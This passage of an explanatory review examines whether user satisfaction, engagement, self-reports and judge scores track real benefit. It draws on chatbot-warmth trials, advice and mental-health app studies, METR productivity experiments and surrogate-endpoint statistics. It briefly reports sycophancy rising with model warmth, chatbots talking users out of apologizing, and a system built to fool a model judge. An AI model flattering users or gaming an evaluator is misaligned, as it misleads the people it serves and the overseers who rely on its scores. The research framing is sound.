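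Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their wanting rose while their liking fell. If each person's two trends were unrelated and equally likely to rise or fall, a quarter of people would land in this group by chance, so the 23% figure alone is weak evidence of dependency. Comparing the models is more informative and suggests one additional case for every 23 people who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one.

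A dose-response curve shows how an effect changes with the dose, which here is λ. Engagement peaked at λ = 0.5 and fell at λ = 1, which suggests that people did not simply prefer more warmth. At λ = 1, the model's displays of emotion may have seemed false. With only five doses, the true peak could be somewhat to either side of 0.5. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale, and newer models tended to score higher.

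A developer who increased warmth until ratings stopped improving would therefore stop well short of the extreme. But attachment and the wish for future AI companionship peaked at the same level of warmth, so the developer could not detect either from the ratings. Warmth also increased sycophancy. On a benchmark, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 37% to 89% as λ increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used.

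Kirk and colleagues found that using warm rather than cold models did not measurably improve people's health. After four weeks, the difference between the two groups was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (margin of error ±0.05) and 0.04 for social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others. The margins of error are narrow enough to rule out all but very small benefits of warmth, at least over a month and in the general population.

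The evidence is weaker on whether a month with any chatbot helps, because Kirk and colleagues had to compare the four-week group with the single-session group, and participants were not randomly assigned to one or the other. People who discussed personal matters for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as those who had done so once. People who debated policy for a month seemed to do better than their single-session counterparts. However, the paper reports a gain of 0.09 standard deviations with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, and these figures can't all be right if the interval is symmetric around the estimate, as is usual.

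### Advice that people follow

Apart from any effect of warmth and flattery, a chatbot could still make people better off by giving useful advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes in July 2025, and about 95% returned two to three weeks later.

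Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Luettgau and colleagues varied whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, asked for specific steps, and included personal details about the user, which gave eight versions. A ninth group, the control, talked to the same model about hobbies.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they followed the advice. Personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two settings made no clear difference. Even among people who called their problem very severe, 62% followed the advice.

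The study combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score, which did not improve relative to the control. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Luettgau and colleagues describe the early difference as a temporary reduction in well-being. But they also report that talking about hobbies briefly lifted people's mood, so the early difference may only reflect a lift that the advice groups didn't get.

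The hobby group controls for the model, the 20 minutes of conversation and the novelty, so any difference between the groups must come from discussing a problem instead of a pastime. It can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one. If both kinds of conversation had raised well-being by the same amount, the trial would have shown no effect. Both groups returned to roughly where they had started, which makes a large lasting benefit unlikely, but nobody knows how people without a chatbot would have scored that month. The control chatbot also gave advice, such as games to try, and 59.5% of its users followed it.

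A single session is also a weak treatment. Someone the chatbot persuades to look for a better job is unlikely to have found one three weeks later. People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, but the difference was at least as large for advice about hobbies. The most likely reason is that people who are ready to change something both take advice and feel better.

The trial found no sign that advice made participants more likely to get noticeably worse on short measures of depression or anxiety. About 6% to 8% did in every group. However, a filter had removed potentially harmful replies, which about 1% of participants would otherwise have seen.

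### Apps built to improve mental health

Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, found a much better result for Mindsurf, an app designed to improve mental health. It is based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and return to activities that improve their mood. The app combines an AI chat agent with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. The researchers recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress and gave half of them access immediately and the other half after six months.

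Over those six months, access improved an index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being by 0.29 standard deviations, which is within the range reported for psychotherapy. Half of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those waiting. Severe depression and anxiety also became less common. The women slept about ten minutes longer a night and missed slightly less work. They were also more likely to see a therapist, but this explained at most 5% of the improvement.

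Women waiting for an app know they don't have it, and those who have it may report what they think the researchers want to hear. Angelucci and colleagues tested for this by telling a random subset of participants the study's main hypothesis. Doing so did not enlarge the effects, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain them. Some women may still have felt better because they expected to, and the trial can't separate the chat agent's contribution from that of the diary and the exercises.

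In the first week, 82% of the women in the treatment group opened the app. By the end of six months only 10% did, yet most of the benefit remained. After three months, Angelucci and colleagues randomly extended access for half of the group. Those women used the app for 68 minutes more than the others but gained no further benefit.

Flourish, an app for students, has a chatbot that suggests activities such as writing down three good things or complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to the app or a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings and did somewhat better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change.

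This evidence is weaker than the Mexican trial's. The six favorable results all have p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. Six such results would be unlikely if the app did nothing, but any one of them could be due to chance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and another holds shares in it, although colleagues without these ties collected the data. The company has registered a larger trial, *Student Flourishing with the Flourish mobile app*, with an estimated 2,500 students and, again, a waiting list.

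### Why the results differ

| Trial | Compared with | Time spent with the chatbot | Measure of approval | Well-being at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Talking about hobbies with the same model | 20 minutes | Ratings of the conversation; advice followed | No detectable gain |
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder versions of the same model | 20 sessions of 5–10 minutes | Ratings after every session | No detectable gain |
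| Angelucci and colleagues | Waiting | About 4 hours over six months | None reported, only use | Better by 0.25–0.30 SD |
| Cachia and colleagues | Waiting | 5–20 minutes a week for six weeks | Open comments; use | More positive feelings, no less distress |

Time spent with the chatbot may explain why one conversation with GPT-4o changed nothing, but it can't explain why Kirk's trial and the Mexican one had different results. Participants in Kirk's trial spent roughly 100 to 200 minutes with their chatbot. Women in the Mexican trial who had Mindsurf for three months used it for about 175 minutes, and they were already 0.3 standard deviations better off after the first month.

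The choice of control explains more. Comparing an app with a waiting list measures the effect of everything that comes with the app, including hope and the feeling that someone is paying attention. Comparing two chatbots removes the effects they share. Suppose any friendly chatbot improved well-being by 0.2 standard deviations and warmth added nothing. A trial with a waiting list would show a gain of 0.2, a trial of warm against cold models would show zero, and both results would be correct. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a month of personal conversations in Kirk's study helped people no more than a single conversation did.

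The Mexican women also had more room to improve, since all had some distress when they joined, whereas the British trials recruited from the general population. The students, who were not selected for distress, improved in positive feelings but not in depression or anxiety, which fits this explanation. Mindsurf also taught its users things to do when they weren't using it. Angelucci and colleagues estimate that better sleep and healthier habits account for 34% to 48% of the benefit, though users were not randomly assigned to adopt those habits. A therapeutic design does not guarantee a benefit, since the long-term evidence on Woebot was weak.

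These trials differed in both population and product, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed. A trial that gave distressed people either Mindsurf or an ordinary friendly chatbot would help separate the two effects.

The successful trials don't show that liking a chatbot predicts benefiting from it. Angelucci and colleagues report how much women used the app, not how much they liked it, and the heaviest users did not gain the most. Cachia and colleagues treat frequent use as a sign of the app's appeal, but they had asked students to use it at least twice a week. When students described the experience in their own words, 58% mentioned better well-being, but there was no rating to compare with the questionnaires. Luettgau and colleagues collected ratings but used them to predict who would follow the advice, not who would feel better. Only Kirk's trial varied what people liked and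 measured both liking and well-being. It found that liking rose but well-being did not.

### Is enjoyment a benefit in itself?

If enjoyment counts as a benefit in itself, Kirk's warm models left people better off. Participants' mood after a conversation was 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than with cold models, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. When people use a chatbot purely for fun, as they would a film or a card game, a rating after each conversation comes close to measuring the intended outcome, and unchanged scores on a depression questionnaire don't mean the chatbot has failed.

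The argument weakens the longer people use the chatbot. The mood benefit started small and shrank over the month, while attachment grew. If people return more because they would miss the chatbot than because they enjoy it, their return is poor evidence of pleasure. People also lose little if an evening with a chatbot replaces television and more if it replaces time with a friend, but the trial did not report what they gave up.

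The argument is even weaker for advice. When a chatbot talks someone out of apologizing, the friend who never hears the apology is harmed too, and the user's rating doesn't measure that harm. The users may not have got what they wanted either. Cheng's participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", because they thought they were getting an outside opinion rather than encouragement.

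## Can usage and self-reported benefit be trusted instead?

People who have used an AI system in their own work for months know it far better than someone who votes after one conversation, so a company has some reason to trust them when they say it helps, or to check whether they keep using it. But to say how much time the system saved, they have to know how long the work would have taken without it, and people who use it every day rarely find out.

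### Faster by their own estimate

In early 2025, METR tested how well experienced programmers judge AI's effect on how long their work takes. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

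The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Economics experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

These developers could generally judge time reasonably well. Their predictions for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI. The trial's main outcome also relied on self-reports, since developers recorded how long each task took. When Becker and colleagues used the length of screen recordings instead, the slowdown on the same tasks barely changed (25% against 24%). So the developers could report how long a task had taken, but were wrong about how that compared with the time it would have taken without AI.

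The recordings also show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Some of this may not have felt like work. One developer said he spent the waiting time on Twitter, though waiting took up only about 4% of the time overall.

The 19% figure is out of date because the models were far weaker than current ones. The developers also knew their code unusually well, and Becker and colleagues thought AI could save a lot of time on new or unfamiliar projects. The 39-point gap between what developers believed and what happened is of more lasting interest, although it also comes from only 16 people.

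### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain why they consider its results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was busy found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

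The estimates that METR (2026) published nevertheless lean toward a speedup:

| Developers | Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the newer estimates are consistent with no effect, but they probably understate the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, or by 25%. If the developer keeps three of the tasks where AI helps out of the trial, the measured reduction is from 14 hours to 12, or 14%.

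METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. Its view rests partly on conversations with developers, whose estimates were wrong in the first trial. Developers' refusal to work without AI is no better a measure of speed. It shows that they strongly prefer having AI, but many people in the first trial also preferred having it while it was slowing them down.

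METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI best. However, the design only compares one model with another, so it can't show how either compares with no AI.

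METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic as a whole is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. The estimate is better evidence of a real gain than researchers' impressions alone, but it relies heavily on benchmark tasks with clear answers.

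### Three times the speed, less than three times the value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable.

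Both answers can be right, because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on analysis worth 40 units. With AI, she spends 30 hours on analysis that is worth 50 units and would have taken 50 hours without it. She spends the other ten hours on interactive charts worth only 10 units, which she would not have made without AI because they would have taken 70 hours. She now does 120 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, so she is three times as fast, but her work is worth only 1.5 times as much (60 units instead of 40).

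METR doubts that even the value figures are accurate. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group, though their work may also differ. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results for two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

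Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the trial had different participants and measured time instead of value. But developers in the trial wrongly believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, a speedup of 1.25 times, which is close to the respondents' estimate. Agreement between self-reports from different groups therefore doesn't show that they are accurate.

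Survey respondents also said what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. METR considers this weak evidence because it used a model to estimate the salaries, some respondents offered more than they were likely to earn, and much of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

### Seven hours saved and a growing backlog

Scientists also report large time savings. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research, but many also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

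The seven-hour estimate has the same weakness as the METR developers' 20%, because the scientists had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI. Most of the researchers behind the study also work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI. Even if the estimate is right, the time saved may not lead to more results.

Suppose a laboratory proposes and tests four hypotheses a month. If AI helps it propose eight but experiments take as long as before, it still finishes four tests a month, and its backlog grows by four. Saved hours can ease the shortage only if the people who saved them can run experiments and the laboratory has spare equipment. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) reports that AI helps less with laboratory work, and Codreanu says in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that such tasks still limit discovery.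 *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that scientists also spend some of the saved time checking what AI produces.

A growing backlog of hypotheses isn't necessarily a bad sign. A laboratory that has eight hypotheses but can test only four may get better results from the same number of experiments by choosing the best ones. But it must be able to tell which ones are promising, and Codreanu and colleagues also report a shift toward safer questions.

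In software, the gain shrinks at each step toward the user. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%. Those developers had only 50% more projects and 30% more releases than developers without AI. More apps reached the popular app stores, but downloads and reviews did not rise to match. (Downloads are a harsh test, because people may not install more apps just because more exist.)

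Some of the time that AI saves one person is spent on extra work by others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. The gains may still outweigh the losses, since a large percentage increase in a small amount of review time may add few hours. But a developer can truthfully report saving an hour that a colleague then spends checking the code.

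### Why people keep using a tool

After METR's first trial ended, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, though only 44% had used it before. Becker and colleagues doubt that mistaken beliefs about speed fully explain the continued use, and suggest that some developers accepted slower work because it was easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. Easier work benefits the developer, but it doesn't necessarily give an employer more software per hour.

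People also keep using AI out of habit. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. Participants often used AI when it was inefficient, and they overestimated how much time and effort it saved. Those who had used it earlier in the session were more likely to use it again, and their misjudgment became more entrenched. Habit may explain less of the use on harder tasks, where AI can help more.

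Lost skill can make a tool look better over time. Say a task takes a programmer 100 minutes without AI and 90 minutes with it. After a year of relying on AI, the same task takes 120 minutes without it and still takes 90 with it. The measured saving has grown from 10% to 25%, which gives the programmer a stronger reason to keep the tool, but they get no more done with it than before. Becker and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. In METR's second trial, one developer compared programming without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The remark could reflect either a large benefit or lost skill.

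Usage can also reflect pressure from colleagues or employers. BizPac Review (2026) reports a poll by the journal *Nature* in which 66% of scientists used AI for research at least monthly, but 23% thought AI was having a positive effect on science and 31% a negative one. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student, told *Nature* that researchers who want to keep up with colleagues are "left without a choice". A scientist can sensibly use a tool to stay competitive while believing that science would be better off if nobody had it. If a company tells its staff to use AI and tracks whether they do, its usage figures partly measure compliance.

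### When longer sessions mean less benefit

Continued use of a tool, like acceptance of a code suggestion, may have little to do with its benefit. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people whose choices in the moment differ from what they want on reflection. In the paper's example, a party host may refill a bowl of potato chips because a guest emptied it, although the guest would like it taken away.

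The model describes someone looking through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to the person's reflective side, and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but each item has a probability p of triggering an impulse to continue anyway. On average, a visit then gives

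session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the person wants, and the second covers the part that impulse adds. The reflective side decides whether to visit at all, and does so only if the net benefit is positive. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results are:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
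|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat compulsive | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more compulsive | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees only session length would rate nine items nearly as highly as ten, although the user gets a tenth of the benefit. If it keeps making the content more compulsive, sessions lengthen until the benefit reaches zero, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only compulsiveness changes, the level that maximizes session length always leaves the user with no net benefit.

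Compulsive content can also be better. If v rises by 0.8p, so that it is 2.4 when p = 0.5, the benefit first rises from 5 to 6 and then falls to zero just before p reaches 0.9. Session length increases throughout, so it is a good guide to benefit only at first.

In the model, returning is a better sign of benefit than staying long, because people return only when they expect to benefit. But returning shows only that they expect some benefit, not how much. The model also assumes that people estimate their benefit correctly, which the developers in METR's first trial did not do. It does not cover people who come to want a chatbot more while enjoying it less.

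*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to users who try to steer an algorithm, and applies it to chatbots. A long conversation may help a student but waste the time of an engineer who wants a quick answer. A therapy chatbot that keeps validating its user may prolong conversations while delaying progress. In Shirali's model, users can teach the algorithm what they want by turning down tempting content, but only if they think far enough ahead for the sacrifice to be worthwhile. Giving them a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an additional click to show disinterest, makes this much easier.

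### What users know that a trial leaves out

Users notice some things that trials miss. METR timed tasks, so a developer who finished in the same time but felt less tired would show no gain. In the second trial, some developers said AI changed the quality of their finished work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. Others chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents. Timing each task misses much of this, but users can consider all of it when deciding whether to renew a subscription.

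Continued use can also be a better sign of benefit than a trial's average, because people can stop using a tool that doesn't help them. Suppose a tool saves half of its users an hour a week and makes the other half lose an hour. A randomized trial would find no average effect, but if the people who lose time notice and stop, everyone who still uses the tool is benefiting. Usage also reflects new versions sooner, since people try them within days, whereas METR's first trial appeared in July 2025 and tested models that developers had mostly used in February and March.

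The reliability of usage and self-reports depends on people noticing a tool's benefits and drawbacks. Someone who uses AI to transcribe interviews can compare the transcript with the recording and remembers typing the last one by hand, so their opinion deserves a lot of weight. But a student can't easily tell how much practice they have missed, and a programmer may never hear about the extra work for a reviewer. Long experience with a tool doesn't help much if its drawbacks affect someone else or appear months later.

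METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap, cover many kinds of work and can reach staff inside AI companies. It recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be better able to judge it than the person doing the work. It also suggests changing its question about giving up AI so that some respondents would actually lose access for a month. Respondents would then have a reason to answer carefully, and those who lost access would find out how they work without it.

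## How can a proxy be tested against the outcome it stands for?

A company can rely more safely on satisfaction, usage or a judge's score if it has compared that measure with the outcome. The tutoring company could easily check, from one year's data, whether pupils who liked the tutor did better on the spring test than pupils who didn't. Medical statisticians call this kind of link individual-level surrogacy. But the company has to choose between versions of the tutor, so it needs to know whether changes that raise satisfaction also raise test results. Statisticians call this link between the effects of treatments trial-level surrogacy. Testing for it takes a number of experiments, each measuring both satisfaction and test results.

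### One point for each trial

A proxy can have a strong individual-level link and almost no trial-level link. Some breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery. If doctors then find no invasive cancer in the tissue they remove, the patient has had a complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that patients with a complete response later suffered relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of other patients. Yet across 12 randomized trials with 11,955 patients, drugs that produced more complete responses did not reliably give patients more time free of such events.

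To test a proxy against an outcome, researchers treat each trial as one data point. They calculate the treatment's effect on the proxy and its effect on the outcome, plot one against the other, and fit a line through the points. The slope is how much the outcome effect grows with each unit of proxy effect. R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. For complete response, R² was 0.03.

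Other proxies predict their outcomes much better. In eight trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, the time until relapse or death predicted patients' survival with an R² of 0.85. A fifth of these patients relapse or die within about six years, but it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die, so using this proxy could halve the length of a trial.

Buyse and colleagues explain the failures partly by confounding and by direct effects of the treatment, both of which can also produce the surrogate paradox. The third reason, which they consider arguably the most important, is that doctors may switch to more aggressive treatment when a patient has not had a complete response. This can cancel the difference between two drugs. Something similar could happen with the algebra tutor if teachers give extra lessons to pupils with poor homework marks. A version of the tutor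 that lowers those marks might then not harm spring results.

### Six changes to the tutor

In an invented example, the tutoring company has run six randomized trials, each testing one change to the tutor. It measured how many points each change added to pupils' preference for the tutor and to their spring test scores.

| Change | Effect on preference | Effect on test score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
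| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −1 |
| D | 4 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 0 |
| F | 6 | 1 |

The average preference effect is 3.5 and the average test effect is 0.5. Multiplying each change's distances from these two averages and adding up the products gives 0.5. The squared distances add up to 17.5 for preference and 5.5 for test scores, so

slope = 0.5/17.5 ≈ 0.03

R² = 0.5²/(17.5 × 5.5) ≈ 0.003

The fitted line predicts a gain of 0.43 points for change A and 0.57 for change F, which is practically no difference, so preference is almost no help in choosing which change to release. If the company chose the most popular one, it would gain 1 point instead of the 2 points from change B. Within each of the six trials, the pupils who liked the tutor best might still have had the best results, for example because keen pupils both enjoy algebra and do well at it.

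Six trials are too few to show whether preference is a useful guide to test scores. The 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.75 to 0.81. At the upper end, preference would be an excellent guide, since five more points of preference would bring about four more points on the test. The company therefore has no evidence that preference is useful, but can't rule it out. Sixty trials with the same pattern would narrow the interval to between −0.12 and 0.18, but each trial takes most of a year, so no tutoring company is going to run that many.

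Measurement error can make the relationship between a proxy and its outcome look weaker or stronger than it is. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows how it can hide a real relationship, using an invented customer-support assistant. The true R² between proxy effects and outcome effects is 0.6, but noise makes up 20% of the variation in the measured proxy effects and 50% of the variation in the measured outcome effects. The observed R² would be only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

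Error can also make a proxy and an outcome look related when they aren't. If chance puts more keen pupils in the group that gets the new version, that group will report higher satisfaction and get better test results even if the change did nothing. *Evaluating for the Long Term*, by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about such problems. A company can detect this error by running the analysis on placebo experiments, in which it divides users at random but changes nothing. To remove the error, it can randomly split the users in each real experiment into two halves, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other, so that the same chance imbalance can't raise both.

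The trials also have to test changes that are similar to one another. Schultzberg constructs an example in which two kinds of change each have an R² of zero, but pooling them gives an R² of 0.81. This could happen if new models raised both preference and learning, while new wording raised neither. The company could then use preference to tell a new model from new wording, which it can do without measuring preference, but not to choose between two models. Even a well-tested relationship can weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease got worse predicted survival with an R² of 0.98 when few later treatments existed. Buyse and colleagues cite a more recent analysis, covering a period with more treatments, that found an R² of 0.46.

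### Offline scores against live experiments

AI companies have begun to test their own proxies this way. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes 27 experiments on an AI assistant at Meta, with 489 comparisons, each between a new version and the existing one. The proxy is a model that predicts from the assistant's answers whether the user will come back within six hours. The outcome is the measured change in engagement over seven days.

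One batch of experiments included 22 comparisons between models of different capability tiers. All 22 showed a clear effect on engagement, and the raw proxy score predicted the wrong direction every time. A formula that Meta had already settled on predicted all 22 correctly. It combined the raw score with three other pieces of information, including whether the new model belonged to a higher tier. In the next eight experiments, the formula made 75 definite predictions, of which 58 were correct, 17 were for changes with no clear effect, and none were in the wrong direction. The raw score made 72 definite predictions, of which 24 were correct and 31 were in the wrong direction.

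Past experiments can therefore correct a proxy that would otherwise mislead. However, most of the improvement came from knowing the models' tiers. When both models were in the same tier, the formula's advantage over the raw score was small enough to be chance. The result is also limited because engagement is itself a proxy.

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, tried the method on headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. A model judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Across 183 tests, the effect on this rating predicted the effect on clicks with an R² of only 0.023, although both measurements were fairly precise. This is unsurprising because a headline that gives away the point leaves less reason to click. A decision rule based on these data would release a headline without a live test only if it improved the rating by 134 points, which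 is impossible because the scale only goes up to 100.

Even a good proxy can leave most experiments necessary. In Schultzberg's customer-support example, where R² is 0.6, a company that accepts a 10% risk of choosing wrongly could release 14% of its changes and drop 6% based on the proxy alone, but it would still need to test the other 80% live.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Most developers have too few long trials to draw such a line. Economists have a method that needs only one short-term experiment, plus older data on how short-term results relate to the long-term outcome. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measures into one prediction of the later outcome, then compare that prediction between the treated and untreated groups.

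For the tutor, the early measures might be homework marks and a supervised quiz after a month. Say that in earlier years' data, the best prediction of the spring result gives homework a weight of 0.1 and the quiz a weight of 0.6. If a new version raises homework marks by 0.30 standard deviations and lowers quiz scores by 0.05, its predicted effect on the spring test is

0.1 × 0.30 + 0.6 × (−0.05) = 0

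The large gain in homework and the small loss on the quiz cancel out. A manager looking at the two numbers separately would probably have released the new version.

The prediction is correct on average under three assumptions. The groups must be comparable at the start, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must capture the whole effect of the treatment, which is Prentice's criterion applied to several measures at once. They must also predict the outcome equally well in the old data and in the experiment. This last assumption could easily fail for the tutor, because pupils in earlier years earned their homework marks without it.

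Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training program that California ran for welfare recipients in the 1980s. In Riverside, one of the sites, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set that result aside and tried to predict it from the first year and a half of Riverside data, using data on 13,725 people at three other sites to set the weights. The index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the early effect would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because much of the effect later faded.

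The index's success depended on how many quarters of early data it used. With one quarter, it estimated an effect of only 1.1 points, and only the nine-year result showed that six quarters were enough. There were also signs that the relationship between the early measures and the long-term outcome differed somewhat between Riverside and the other sites. Without the assumption that the early measures capture the whole effect, the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

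Hidden differences between people can also distort the weights. A person with a lot of free time uses a product heavily both this month and next year, so in past data, raising use now will appear to raise use later. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that an index built on such data can overestimate long-term effects, and may even make a change that drives users away look beneficial.

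A simpler option is to measure the outcome itself earlier. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data on a measure at Netflix to predict the effect on the same measure after 63 days. Conclusions based on the predictions matched those based on the 63-day results about 95% of the time. But the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the later results would have justified launching. Agreement can be high despite these misses because most changes have no clear effect. If 10 of 100 changes deserve a launch and the predictions miss three of them but are right about the rest, the conclusions still agree for 97.

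The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues consulted found that elaborate indexes rarely outperform this kind of early measurement. They also agreed that long-term effects seldom have the opposite sign from short-term ones. Facebook found an exception when it switched off some of its safeguards against low-quality content for a random group of users, whose activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. The tutoring company would probably do better to spend its money on a short supervised quiz than on a better satisfaction survey. However, nine weeks of viewing on Netflix is very different from a year of algebra.

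### Remedies that keep up with new models

By the time a year-long trial ends, the company will have replaced the model it tested, so it needs safeguards that work in the meantime. These vary widely in cost and supporting evidence.

**Keeping an outcome measure out of training.** In the reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, only a score that played no part in training showed when the model had begun to get worse. OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update, to let behavior tests block a launch follows the same logic. But such a measure becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between models, because the winner's score is partly luck, as on the Arena. An unbiased final check will then need new tasks or new pupils.

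Staff can also start aiming at the reserved measure. One expert described how a platform might find that engagement after seven days predicts engagement after 60, and then send every user a notification on the seventh day. Engagement on that day would rise, but it would no longer predict much. Schultzberg points out that once a company releases changes based on a proxy, it stops collecting the outcome data that would show when the proxy has failed. The company should therefore still test a random share of those changes in a live experiment, which delays a few good releases by some weeks.

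**Re-grading a sample.** Experts can check a small share of the answers that a cheap judge has scored, as when METR had maintainers review patches that had passed automated tests. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used more expensive, trusted scores for 5% of answers to correct a model judge's scores for the rest. The corrected scores ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost, and the check also detected a system built to fool the judge.

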